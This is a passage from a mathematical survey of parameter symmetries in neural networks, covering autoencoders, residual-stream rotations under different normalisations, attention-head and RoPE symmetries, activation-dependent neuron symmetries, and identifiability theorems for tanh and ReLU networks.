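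Kunin and colleagues came to this result while trying to explain a report by Plaut (2018) that one can read the principal directions off a trained linear autoencoder, which the GL(k) symmetry should rule out. The directions were recoverable because Plaut's implementation included an L2 penalty. The singular value decomposition factors the decoder into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. An element of O(k) changes only the rotation next to the latent code, so the rotation that holds the principal directions stays the same. Kunin and colleagues also prove that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder at every critical point of the penalised loss.

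With a single input and a one-number code, the best weights without a penalty form the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. A small penalty leaves only two solutions, both with w₁ = w₂, which lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but slightly closer to zero. They correspond to the two members of O(1), 1 and −1.

Penalizing each hidden unit with a different strength removes more of the symmetry. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) shows that only reflections remain at the best solutions. A general rotation would mix units that have different penalties, and a permutation would exchange them, but reversing a unit's sign leaves its penalty the same.

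An activation on the code can rule out a change of basis. A sparse autoencoder, which researchers use to break a model's activations into features they hope to interpret, typically applies a ReLU to a long code. Suppose that g adds the second entry of the code to the first. The ReLU maps both (1, 0) and (1, −1) to (1, 0), so any matrix h applied afterwards gives the same result for both. But if g is applied before the ReLU, the two vectors become (1, 0) and (0, −1), which the ReLU maps to (1, 0) and (0, 0). These results differ, so no h applied after the ReLU can reproduce the effect of applying g before it.

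Negative entries fail for a similar reason. The ReLU maps −1 and −2 to zero, but reversing their signs first gives 1 and 2. Each row of g can therefore have only one nonzero entry, which must be positive. The remaining group consists of permutations, positive scalings and their combinations.

A sparse autoencoder's training loss often penalises the sum of the absolute values in the code, to keep most of them at zero. The scalings can shrink this penalty without making the code any sparser. Halving one row of the encoder and its bias, and doubling the matching decoder column, leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that feature's penalty. Repeating this brings the penalty towards zero. A common remedy is to require every decoder column to have length one, which rules out rescaling and leaves only permutations. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*,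 proves that the training objective doesn't depend on the order of the features, so a feature's number has no meaning by itself.

Unit-length columns would restrict the basis even without the ReLU. If u and v are two such columns, the squared length of au + bv is a² + b² + 2ab(u·v). This equals 1 for every angle between u and v only if one coefficient is 0 and the other is 1 or −1. The only symmetries of a linear code with this constraint are therefore permutations and sign flips.

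### Privileged and unprivileged bases

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call a basis privileged if some aspect of the architecture, such as a ReLU activation, "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions". In terms of symmetries, a basis is unprivileged if the architecture allows it to change continuously into other bases that mix the coordinates. A linear code therefore has an unprivileged basis, while the hidden neurons of an MLP have a privileged one. Elhage and colleagues also count the residual stream and the queries, keys and values inside attention heads as unprivileged.

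A larger symmetry group leaves fewer quantities unchanged. Under O(k), individual coordinates are arbitrary, but lengths and angles are the same in every equivalent version of the network. Under GL(k), lengths and angles are arbitrary too. In both cases, other bases would work equally well, but training can still favour particular coordinates, for example if the optimiser treats each weight separately.

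### Testing the claim that any invertible matrix works

Elhage and colleagues argue that one can rotate the residual stream by rotating every matrix that interacts with it. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* extends this to any invertible matrix R. One multiplies the embeddings and the output of every sublayer by R, and applies R⁻¹ before every sublayer and before the unembedding.

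Without normalisation, the recipe works. The stream starts as Rs instead of s. Each matrix A that reads from the stream becomes AR⁻¹, and AR⁻¹Rs = As, so the queries, keys, values and hidden neurons don't change. As with a single scale on the stream, each sublayer adds R times its old output, and the unembedding cancels the R at the end.

The same R has to appear throughout the model. A vector that the embedding adds to the stream is still part of the sum at the last layer, so the matrices that read from the stream in late layers need the same R⁻¹ as those in early layers. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers for large models, describes the resulting symmetry as a coupling across the whole network.

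Biases and the MLP's activation do not break this symmetry in a complete transformer, although *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) lists both among the things that do. The reading matrix cancels R before the activation, and a bias that adds to the stream can be multiplied by R like any other term. Sweeney tested the point about biases on TinyLlama, a small language model, after adding biases to its first layer. Changing the coordinates without also transforming these biases changed a logit by up to 10.1.

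François and Ravera also call the rotation "representation covariance" rather than a parameter redundancy. That description fits a single block, since its input and output vectors both rotate. But in a complete model, the embedding introduces the rotation and the unembedding removes it, so the map from tokens to logits is unchanged and the rotation is a parameter symmetry.

### Rotations under RMS norm

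RMS norm without a gain divides s by its length and multiplies the result by √d, where d is the width of the stream. Suppose R doubles the first coordinate. The vector (0, 4) and its normalised form stay the same. But (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), which RMS norm turns into (1.18, 0.78). Applying R⁻¹ gives (0.59, 0.78), whereas the original model had (0.85, 1.13). The result is correct for the first vector but 31% too small for the second, so no fixed change to the reading matrices can make both correct.

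In general, with N for RMS norm,

N(Rs) = (‖s‖/‖Rs‖)·R·N(s).

A reading matrix can compensate for every s only if the ratio ‖s‖/‖Rs‖ is constant. R must then be cQ, where Q is a rotation or reflection in O(d) and the positive number c is the single overall scale of the stream. Q is an exact symmetry for any ε, unlike the scale, because it doesn't change the root mean square. Since N(cQs) = Q·N(s), each reading matrix A becomes AQᵀ, where Qᵀ is the transpose and inverse of Q.

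Most RMS norms have a separate gain for each coordinate. Let D be the diagonal matrix of gains, so that the reading matrix computes A·D·N(s). A rotation of the stream turns N(s) into Q·N(s), and replacing the product AD by ADQᵀ restores the result:

(ADQᵀ)(Q·N(s)) = A·D·N(s).

To store the new product, one can fold the gains into the reading matrix, which becomes ADQᵀ, and set every gain to one. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this version and credits the rotation result to Ashkboos and colleagues (2024). If no gain is zero, one can instead keep D and use ADQᵀD⁻¹ as the reading matrix.

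For example, take gains of 2 and 1, the reading row (1, 1) and s = (3, 4). RMS norm changes s to (0.85, 1.13), the gains scale this to (1.70, 1.13), and the dot product with the row is 2.83. Folding the gains into the row gives (2, 1). A quarter turn changes s to (−4, 3), which normalises to (−1.13, 0.85), and changes the folded row to (−1, 2). The dot product of the normalised vector and the turned row is again 1.13 + 1.70 = 2.83. With the original gains kept separate, the stored row would be (−0.5, 2).

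Sweeney finds that RMS norm allows only signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and reverse the signs of any of them. This group is smaller than O(d) because Sweeney doesn't let the reading matrices absorb the gains. Each reading matrix may change only from A to AQᵀ, so the gain matrix D would have to become QDQᵀ, which is generally not diagonal. The exceptions are signed permutations, and rotations among coordinates whose gains are equal in every normalisation layer. Sweeney found no pair of such coordinates in five public models. This restriction suits work that needs to keep track of individual coordinates. Without it, all of O(d) preserves the function of a model with a separate unembedding matrix.

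Numerical tests support both results. When Sweeney applied random signed permutations to five RMS-norm models of up to eight billion parameters, no logit changed by more than 0.00013. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a language model whose RMS norms each had a single gain shared by all coordinates. The rotations slightly raised the loss on average, but by far less than the usual variation between random seeds. Such small differences are consistent with rounding error.

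### The all-ones direction under layer norm

Layer norm subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every coordinate of s has no effect. R must preserve this property, but a quarter turn of the first two coordinates does not. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) have the same layer norm, but the turn changes them to (−2, 1, 3) and (−3, 2, 4), whose layer norms are about (−1.30, 0.16, 1.14) and (−1.36, 0.34, 1.02). A fixed matrix cannot map one vector to two different ones, so the reading matrices cannot compensate.

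R must therefore carry the all-ones vector 1 to a multiple of itself. Combining this with the RMS norm condition gives

R = cQ + 1wᵀ,

where Q is in O(d) and sends 1 to either 1 or −1, c is positive, and w is any vector for which R is invertible. The term 1wᵀ only adds multiples of 1, which layer norm removes. In three dimensions, the allowed rotations include those about the axis through (1, 1, 1). One of them is a third of a turn, which takes (1, 2, 3) to (3, 1, 2). Reading matrices absorb Q and the gains as they do with RMS norm, and their biases can absorb the bias of the layer norm.

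In Sweeney's test on GPT-2, which uses layer norm, reordering the coordinates preserved the logits up to rounding error, but reversing the signs of randomly chosen coordinates changed a logit by 105.8.

Converting the model to RMS norm removes the restriction, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses this conversion to allow any rotation. Restoring the original layer norms after the rotation would change the model's function unless the rotation preserved the all-ones direction.

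### Tied embeddings

Some language models save parameters by using the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. Let E have one column for each token, so the tied unembedding is Eᵀ. Without normalisation, replacing E by RE changes the logits from Eᵀs to EᵀRᵀRs. These are equal for every E and s only if RᵀR is the identity, so tying reduces GL(d) to O(d). An L2 penalty on an encoder and decoder has the same effect.

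Combining a tie with a final gain is more restrictive. With RMS norm, the logits are EᵀD·N(s), where D now holds the gains of the final normalisation. Elsewhere in the model, a reading matrix can absorb both its gains and the rotation. Here the reading matrix is Eᵀ, and the tie already fixes how it changes.

Sweeney proves that signed permutations preserve the tie. A short derivation, which isn't part of Sweeney's proof, shows what happens to all the other rotations:

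1. Replace E by QE, which makes the unembedding EᵀQᵀ, and allow the final gains to change from D to another diagonal matrix D′.
2. The new logits are EᵀQᵀD′Q·N(s).
3. They equal the old logits for every E and s only if QᵀD′Q = D, which is the same as D′Q = QD.
4. The entry of this equation in row i and column j is g′ᵢQᵢⱼ = Qᵢⱼgⱼ, where g′ᵢ and gⱼ are the new and old gains. Qᵢⱼ can therefore be nonzero only if g′ᵢ = gⱼ.

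If the old gains are all different, each row of Q has only one nonzero entry, so Q is a signed permutation and the tie rules out every continuous rotation. In two dimensions, for example, a rotation by an angle θ would give the new gain matrix an off-diagonal entry of (g₁ − g₂) sin θ cos θ, which is zero only if the two gains are equal or θ is a multiple of a quarter turn.

If some of the final gains are equal, Q can still rotate those coordinates among themselves, and if all of them are equal, every rotation remains. The extra rotations are an architectural symmetry when the architecture has a single shared gain, as in the model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah rotated, but a solution-dependent degeneracy when separately learned gains happen to be equal. Gains before other sublayers don't matter here, because the reading matrices can absorb them. Some gains within a layer are exactly equal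 because models store their weights with limited precision. Sweeney found layers in which as many as 345 coordinates shared their gain with another coordinate, so a tied model may keep a few continuous rotations at its trained weights.

One can still rotate a tied model by first giving it a separate unembedding matrix, equal to EᵀD, and setting the final gains to one. This keeps the function the same but adds a matrix of parameters.

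The table lists the changes of basis that each architecture allows at every weight setting. The last column applies when each coordinate has its own final gain and no two gains coincide.

| Normalisation | Separate unembedding | Tied unembedding |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix | Rotations and reflections (no gains present) |
| RMS norm | Rotations and reflections; one overall scale | Permutations with any sign flips; one overall scale |
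| Layer norm | Rotations and reflections that keep the all-ones direction; one overall scale; added multiples of 1 | Permutations, with or without reversing every sign; one overall scale |

### The residual stream as a gauge theory

van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, derives the rotations under layer norm in the language of particle physics. Before the gain and bias, layer norm places every vector on a sphere inside the space perpendicular to 1. The rotations of this sphere form the group SO(d − 1), the rotations in d − 1 dimensions without the reflections. Van Nierop first allows a different rotation for each weight matrix and then works out which combinations leave the output unchanged. The skip connections, which carry the stream past each sublayer, force all the rotations to be the same.

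A gauge symmetry in physics usually allows a different transformation at each point in space and time, whereas an ordinary transformer allows only one rotation for the whole residual stream. Van Nierop brings the two closer by adding a rotation matrix to every skip connection, which lets the rotation differ from one sublayer to the next. The ordinary transformer is the special case in which every added matrix is the identity. The matrices add as many parameters as symmetries, so they don't reveal any further redundancy in the original model.

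SO(d − 1) has (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 dimensions, which is 293,761 for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 Small. Van Nierop adds the symmetries inside attention heads to get 1,473,409 redundant dimensions, or 1.3% of the model's parameters. This calculation leaves out the learned gains and treats the embedding and unembedding as untied. GPT-2 ties them and has a separate final gain for each coordinate. Unless some of those gains are equal, rotations of the residual stream are not symmetries of GPT-2's own weights, and only the 1,179,648 dimensions that van Nierop attributes to the attention heads remain.

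## Deriving the symmetries of attention heads and hidden neurons

The residual stream allows at most one change of basis for the whole model. Each attention head adds two more, one for its queries and keys and one for its values. The hidden neurons of an MLP allow much less freedom, because an activation function is applied between the MLP's two weight matrices.

### One attention head

Let x_m be the normalised vector at position m. The head computes

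q_m = W_Q x_m + b_Q,  k_n = W_K x_n + b_K,  v_n = W_V x_n + b_V,

and adds W_O(Σₙ α_mn v_n) to the stream at position m. Here α_mn is the fraction that the softmax makes from the score q_m·k_n/√d_k, and d_k is the number of entries in a query or key.

Without the biases, the score is

x_mᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)x_n/√d_k,

and the output is (W_O W_V)(Σₙ α_mn x_n). The four matrices therefore affect the function only through the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V. Papers that write vectors as rows have W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O instead.

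### Queries and keys

For any g in GL(d_k), one can replace W_Q by gW_Q and W_K by g⁻ᵀW_K, where g⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of g. The product is unchanged:

(gW_Q)ᵀ(g⁻ᵀW_K) = W_Qᵀgᵀg⁻ᵀW_K = W_QᵀW_K.

For example, take q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), whose dot product is 5, and let g add the second coordinate to the first. Then q becomes (3, 2). The matrix g⁻ᵀ subtracts the first coordinate from the second, so k becomes (3, −2), and the dot product is 9 − 4 = 5 again. If we applied g to k instead, k would become (4, 1) and the dot product would be 14.

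Papers disagree about the size of the group because they transform the keys differently. François and Ravera apply the same matrix to queries and keys, which allows only O(d_k). They note that a general invertible matrix g would need a compensating change in how one measures dot products, but transforming the keys by g⁻ᵀ already compensates for it. Van Nierop and Zhao et al. use this inverse transpose and get all of GL(d_k). For a head of width 64, GL(d_k) has 64² = 4,096 dimensions, compared with 2,016 for O(d_k).

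The simplest members of this group multiply the queries by c and divide the keys by c. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) applied such scalings to the 12 heads of one layer in a trained text classifier, with factors between 0.159 and 4.53. No logit changed by more than 0.000008, and no prediction changed.

### Values and outputs

The second product, W_O W_V, has the same freedom as a linear encoder and decoder. For any h in GL(d_v), where d_v is the number of entries in a value vector, replacing W_V by hW_V and W_O by W_O h⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged. The averaging step doesn't interfere, because applying h to each value before averaging gives the same result as applying it afterward. The matrices g and h can be chosen independently, so one head of width 64 has 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 dimensions of redundancy.

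### What happens to the biases

The query, key and value biases change with their matrices, so b_Q becomes gb_Q, b_K becomes g⁻ᵀb_K and b_V becomes hb_V. The output bias stays the same because W_O h⁻¹ already undoes the change of basis. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives these rules for rotations. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gets the same result by treating each bias as an extra column of its matrix that multiplies a constant input of 1.

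The key bias b_K also has a symmetry of its own. Adding a vector t to it raises the score between positions m and n by q_m·t/√d_k. This amount depends on m but not on n, so all the scores that enter one softmax rise equally, and the softmax cancels the change. Setting the key bias to zero therefore leaves the function unchanged. Kozyra and Bronstein list this among the symmetries that their compiler, which handles only reorderings, leaves out. The query bias lacks this symmetry, because adding t to it raises the scores by t·k_n/√d_k, which differs from key to key.

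The value bias b_V is redundant for another reason. The fractions α_mn add up to one, so b_V contributes the same vector W_O b_V at every position, whatever the input. Adding t to b_V and subtracting W_O t from the layer's output bias therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged.

The softmax at the end of the model creates a similar redundancy. Zhao and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to every row of the matrix before a softmax shifts all the softmax's inputs by the same amount. For an unembedding matrix, this changes the logits but not the probabilities. If the model ties its embeddings, this also adds the vector to every token's input embedding, which generally changes the probabilities.

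### Reordering heads

The heads in a layer add their outputs to the stream, so their order doesn't matter. Exchanging two heads means exchanging their query, key and value matrices, the corresponding biases, and their blocks of columns in W_O. Mixing the coordinates of two heads would usually change the function, since each head averages its values with its own fractions.

Kozyra and Bronstein report two errors in an earlier graph encoding of transformers by Kofinas and colleagues (2024). The encoding allowed reorderings that mix coordinates from different heads, and it excluded separate reorderings of the values within a head.

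Tran and colleagues write the whole group for H heads as a direct product of S_H with one pair of basis changes per head. Strictly, it is a semidirect product, which is how Kozyra and Bronstein write the version with only reorderings. In a direct product, exchanging two heads and changing a basis would give the same result in either order. But changing the basis of head 1 and then exchanging heads 1 and 2 leaves the new basis in position 2, whereas the opposite order leaves it in position 1. The distinction doesn't affect the number of dimensions.

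### Rotary position encoding

The formulas so far don't depend on the distance between two tokens. Early transformers added a position vector to each token's embedding. Tran and colleagues note that this only shifts the input to attention, so a head keeps its full symmetry group. But if the position vectors are fixed rather than learned, they can't change along with the embeddings, which generally rules out changes of basis in the residual stream.

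Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many current language models use, acts inside the head. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The first pair turns by one radian per position, and each later pair turns more slowly. If R_m is the matrix of all these rotations at position m, then the dot product becomes

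(R_m q_m)·(R_n k_n) = q_mᵀR_{n−m}k_n,

which depends on position only through the distance n − m.

The matrix R_{n−m} now separates W_Qᵀ from W_K, so an arbitrary g no longer cancels. Take one pair of coordinates with q = (1, 0) and k = (0, 1), and suppose the distance between their positions rotates k by a quarter turn, to (−1, 0). The dot product is then −1. Now let g double the first coordinate of the query, so that g⁻ᵀ halves the first coordinate of the key. The query becomes (2, 0) and the key is still (0, 1), so after the same rotation the dot product is −2.

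Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which matrices remain:

1. Suppose that W_Q changes to gW_Q and W_K to g′W_K. The scores stay the same for all weights and inputs only if gᵀR_τ g′ = R_τ for every distance τ.
2. At distance zero, R_τ is the identity, so g′ must be g⁻ᵀ as before.
3. Substituting this into the first equation gives R_τ g⁻ᵀ = g⁻ᵀR_τ. The change to the keys must therefore commute with every position rotation, and so must g.
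4. If every pair turns at a different speed, a matrix that mixes two pairs doesn't commute with the rotations. The matrix must act on each pair separately.
5. Within a pair, only rotations combined with a scaling commute with rotations.

Complex numbers make the last step easier to see. If the pair (a, b) stands for a + bi, then a position rotation is multiplication by a complex number of length one. Multiplying by any nonzero complex number gives the same result whether it happens before or after the rotation. Each pair's remaining symmetry is therefore multiplication by a nonzero complex number, which has two real dimensions, an angle and a scale. The queries and keys rotate by the same angle, and the keys shrink by the same factor as the queries grow.

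A head of width 64 has 32 pairs, so its query-key symmetry falls from 4,096 dimensions to 64. *GaugeQuant* (2026) counts only the angles, which gives 32, and concludes that this is too few to help compress a model. The value-output symmetry keeps all 4,096 dimensions because RoPE doesn't act on the values.

The result depends on the rotation speeds. Yao and colleagues show that if m pairs turn at the same speed, any invertible m-by-m complex matrix may mix them. If a model leaves some coordinates unrotated, any invertible real matrix may mix those coordinates. With half of a 64-wide head unrotated, the symmetry group would have 32² + 32 = 1,056 dimensions.

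RoPE also removes the freedom in the key bias. Adding t to b_K now changes the dot product by q_mᵀR_{n−m}t, which varies with n, so the softmax doesn't cancel it.

Attention with RoPE has as many parameters as attention without it but fewer symmetries, so its functions form a family with more dimensions. Tran and colleagues make the stronger argument that having fewer symmetries lets it represent a strictly larger class of functions, and that this may explain its popularity. But the family with RoPE doesn't contain the one without it, because a head that rotates every pair can't reproduce, at all distances, the nonzero scores that don't depend on position, which an ordinary head can have.

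### Shared keys and values

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and one set of values. If the shared key matrix changes to g⁻ᵀW_K, every query matrix in the group must change by the same g. Likewise, a change h in the shared values requires h⁻¹ in every output block of the group. Each key-value head therefore has one pair of basis changes, which all its query heads share. *GaugeQuant* states this for rotations of the values, and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) for rotations of the queries and keys. Both arguments also work for general invertible matrices, although RoPE still restricts which matrices are allowed for queries and keys.

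The sharing also restricts how the heads can be reordered. One can reorder the query heads within a group, or reorder whole groups, but not move a single query head to another group. With 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, this leaves about 4 × 10¹⁵ of the 32! (about 3 × 10³⁵) possible orders.

### Normalised queries and keys

In a pre-norm transformer, doubling W_Q doubles the attention scores. Some models prevent this by normalising each query and key, usually with RMS norm, before taking their dot product. The resulting symmetries follow from the properties of RMS norm.

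First suppose that the normalisation has no gain and that the model doesn't use RoPE. RMS norm cancels the scale of its input, so W_Q and W_K can each be multiplied by any positive number, whereas without normalisation the two numbers had to be reciprocals. As in the residual stream, the only other changes of basis that RMS norm allows are rotations and reflections, and the same one must act on both queries and keys. For a head of width 64, the rotations have 2,016 dimensions and the two scales bring the total to 2,018.

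Learned gains reduce this further. If D_Q and D_K are the diagonal matrices of the gains, and N is RMS norm, the dot product is N(q)ᵀD_Q D_K N(k). A continuous rotation would generally make D_Q D_K non-diagonal, and no choice of gains can undo that. But the gains also add a symmetry, because multiplying any query gain by a nonzero number and dividing the matching key gain by it leaves the dot product unchanged. This leaves 64 gain rescalings and two scales, or 66 dimensions. If all the heads in a layer share their gains, they also share the gain rescalings.

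When RoPE follows the normalisation, 34 dimensions of symmetry remain, with or without gains. Without gains, each of the 32 pairs can rotate. With gains, the rotations are lost, but both query gains in a pair can be multiplied by a factor if both of its key gains are divided by the same factor. Two free scales account for the other two dimensions in each case.

Normalising the keys also removes the freedom in the key bias, because adding t to a key changes its length as well as its direction. The values are not normalised, so W_V and W_O keep their full GL(d_v) symmetry.

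### Hidden neurons

In an MLP, W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, a change of basis in the hidden layer is a symmetry only if W₂ can undo it after the activation σ. Reordering the neurons always meets this condition if they all share one activation. Otherwise, only neurons with the same activation can change places.

Further symmetries depend on the activation function. Because tanh is odd, with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the network's output unchanged. Each of the h hidden neurons can be flipped independently, giving 2^h sign choices. Zhao and colleagues mistakenly use the input dimension as the exponent when they write this group. Counting both sign flips and reorderings, three tanh neurons have 2³ × 3! = 48 equivalent arrangements.

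Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged, and each neuron can have its own c. Some other activations need a different factor on the outgoing weights. For example, scaling the input of a squared ReLU by c scales its output by c², so the outgoing weights need a factor of 1/c².

GELU, the activation in GPT-2, looks like a smoothed ReLU but has no scaling symmetry. It is GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.841 to 1.954, a factor of 2.32. Doubling it from −1 to −2 changes the output from −0.159 to −0.046, a factor of 0.29. No single change to the outgoing weights can compensate for both. More generally, if the input is multiplied by a positive factor c, the output would also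 have to scale by c, because GELU(z) is close to z for large positive z. This requires Φ(cz) = Φ(z) for every z, which is true only for c = 1.

Reversing a GELU neuron's sign isn't a symmetry either, since GELU(−z) = GELU(z) − z. The leftover −z terms can cancel among several neurons if their weights happen to have the right values, as in the orientation reversal of ReLU networks, but that is a solution-dependent degeneracy.

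### Gated units

Many recent language models replace the ordinary MLP with a gated unit called SwiGLU, which computes

W_d(SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x).

Here W_g is the gate matrix, W_u the "up" matrix and W_d the "down" matrix, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). SiLU has no scaling symmetry, for the same reason as GELU, so the scale of the gate is fixed. But the up branch has no activation, so multiplying row j of W_u and its bias by c and dividing column j of W_d by c leaves the output unchanged, as Kim shows. For example, if the gate's output is 0.5, the up branch gives 4 and the down weight is 3, the neuron contributes 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6. With c = 2, the up branch gives 8 and the down weight is 1.5, so the neuron still contributes 6.

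Kim and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* state this for positive c. It also holds for negative c because the up branch is linear, so every SwiGLU neuron also has a sign-flip symmetry. If the gate used ReLU instead of SiLU, the gate could also be rescaled by its own positive factor, giving each neuron two continuous dimensions of symmetry.

The up branch doesn't allow a general change of basis, because each of its coordinates multiplies a different gate value. *GaugeQuant* inserts a rotation and its inverse just before W_d, which leaves the output unchanged. W_d can absorb the inverse, but the weights before it can't in general absorb the rotation, so the rotation remains an extra step in the computation and is not a symmetry of the original parameters. Permuting the hidden neurons is still a symmetry, as long as the matching rows of W_g and W_u and columns of W_d move together.

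In the table, k is the width of a head's queries, keys and values, n is the number of hidden neurons, and d is the width of the residual stream. The dimensions for attention are per key-value head, and biases change with their matrices unless the table lists them separately.

| Component | Group | Action on the weights | Continuous dimension | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | GL(k) | W_Q → gW_Q, W_K → g⁻ᵀW_K | k² | RoPE; query-key normalisation |
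| Queries and keys with RoPE | One nonzero complex number per coordinate pair | Same rotation for both; reciprocal scales | k | Query-key normalisation |
| Normalised queries and keys, no gains or RoPE | O(k) and two positive scales | W_Q → aQW_Q, W_K → bQW_K | k(k − 1)/2 + 2 | Learned gains (k + 2 remain); RoPE (k/2 + 2 remain) |
| Values and outputs | GL(k) | W_V → hW_V, W_O → W_O h⁻¹ | k² | An activation or normalisation between W_V and W_O |
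| Key bias | Translations | b_K → b_K + t | k | RoPE; key normalisation |
| Value bias | Translations | b_V → b_V + t, b_O → b_O − W_O t | k | No output bias |
| Order of heads | S_H for H heads | Exchange all matrices, biases and output blocks | 0 | Shared keys and values, in part |
| Unembedding before softmax | Translations | Add one vector to every row | d | Tied embeddings |
| Neurons with any shared activation | S_n | W₁ → PW₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ | 0 | Different activations for different neurons |
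| Tanh neurons | One sign per neuron | Reverse incoming and outgoing weights | 0 | An activation that is not odd |
| ReLU neurons | One positive scale per neuron | Incoming weights times c, outgoing weights divided by c | n | GELU or SiLU |
| SwiGLU neurons | One nonzero scale per neuron | Row of W_u times c, column of W_d divided by c | n | A GELU or SiLU on the up branch |

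## Checking that the list is complete, and counting the redundant dimensions

All the symmetries so far came from finding a change to the weights and checking that its effects cancel. This proves that the change belongs on the list, but not that the list is complete. Proving completeness requires reasoning from the function back to the weights.

### What a completeness theorem says

Zhao and colleagues call a symmetry group complete if it can map any weight setting to any other with the same function, so that every fibre is a single orbit. Hardly any architecture meets this definition exactly. Even the two-weight network w₂w₁x fails, because the fibre of its zero function contains several orbits. Completeness theorems therefore exclude some weight settings, usually a set of measure zero. If any two of the remaining settings compute the same function, one of the listed symmetries maps one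 to the other, and the weights are called "identifiable" up to those symmetries.

A list can also be complete in the weaker sense that it contains every architectural symmetry, even if many weight settings have further redundancy of their own. To prove this, it is enough to find one open region of weight space in which the function determines the weights up to the listed symmetries. Any further architectural symmetry would have to act in that region too, but there it could only take weights to settings that the listed symmetries already reach.

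The standard list of symmetries for tanh networks is complete in both senses. For deep ReLU networks, the list is complete in the weaker sense for many architectures, but it is not complete in the stronger sense.

### Recovering the weights of a tanh network

Héctor Sussmann (1992) proved the first result of this kind, in *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map*. The result covers tanh networks with one hidden layer and no superfluous neurons. This means that every hidden neuron has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, and no two have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones. If two such networks compute the same function, they differ only by reordering neurons and flipping signs.

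One way to prove this uses complex numbers. Take a network with a single input, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ tanh(wⱼx + bⱼ) + c. For real z, tanh(z) stays between −1 and 1, but it becomes infinite at the imaginary points ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on. Neuron j therefore has infinities, called poles, at complex inputs x with real part −bⱼ/wⱼ. They lie on a vertical line at heights that are odd multiples of π/(2|wⱼ|), above and below the real axis. The weights can be recovered from the poles:

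1. Suppose that two networks agree for all real x. Both are given by smooth formulas that extend to complex x, so they also agree there and have the same poles.
2. On one of the vertical lines, take the neuron with the largest |w|. Its first pole is closer to the real axis than any other neuron's pole on that line, so nothing in the same network can cancel it.
3. The other network must have its own first pole at the same point. The neuron responsible for it has the same |w| and the same −b/w, so its incoming weight and bias are the same up to a common sign.
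4. The strength of the pole is a/w, so the outgoing weights also agree up to that sign.
5. Remove the matched pair and repeat until no neurons are left. The constants c must then agree too.

The order matters because neurons can share poles. The neuron tanh(2x + 1) has poles above x = −0.5 at heights 0.79, 2.36, 3.93 and so on. The neuron tanh((2x + 1)/3) has its first pole above the same point, at height 2.36. Both neurons contribute to that pole, but only the first has the pole at 0.79, which is the closest to the real axis. For a network with several inputs, one can apply the same argument along a straight line through the input space, chosen so that different neurons stay different on it.

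Charles Fefferman (1994) extended this to any number of layers in *Reconstructing a Neural Net from Its Output*. Near a pole of a first-layer neuron, the input to the second layer grows without limit, so the second layer's own poles pile up around that point. This pattern can be used to tell the layers apart and recover even the depth and widths. The conditions are stricter than Sussmann's. Weights and biases must be nonzero, biases within a layer must differ in absolute value, and certain ratios of weights must not be simple fractions. Almost all weight settings meet these conditions.

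Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen's *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (1993) works out the group of exchanges and sign flips but does not entirely rule out continuous symmetries, according to *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a page of reading notes. The uniqueness theorems rule these out at generic weights, leaving a finite number of copies of each network. A network with a single layer of ten tanh neurons has 2¹⁰ × 10! copies, or about 3.7 billion.

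*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) lists similar theorems for sigmoids and certain polynomials, but describes the ReLU case as a well-known open problem with only partial results.

### Hidden symmetries in ReLU networks

A ReLU network's function has creases but no poles, so the check has to rely on the creases. With one hidden layer, they are enough to show that the list is complete for almost every weight setting. Zhao and colleagues summarise a theorem by Petzka and colleagues (2020) as saying that only permutations and positive scalings remain unless two neurons share a crease. This summary leaves out a second exception, the orientation reversal that Carroll described, which works for neurons with different creases if their slopes add up to zero.

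*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) gives a criterion that also covers the exceptions. It applies to two ReLU networks with one hidden layer, possibly of different widths, and uses a total for each crease. This total is the sum of the outgoing weights of all the neurons that bend there, each multiplied by the length of that neuron's incoming weight vector, including the bias. The two networks are related by the symmetries in the paper's catalogue exactly when their totals agree at every crease and their leftover linear parts agree. The paper also shows that two networks of the smallest possible width can be related in this way without being related by permutations, sign flips and scalings alone.

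In a deeper network, a later neuron can hide an earlier crease altogether. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1).

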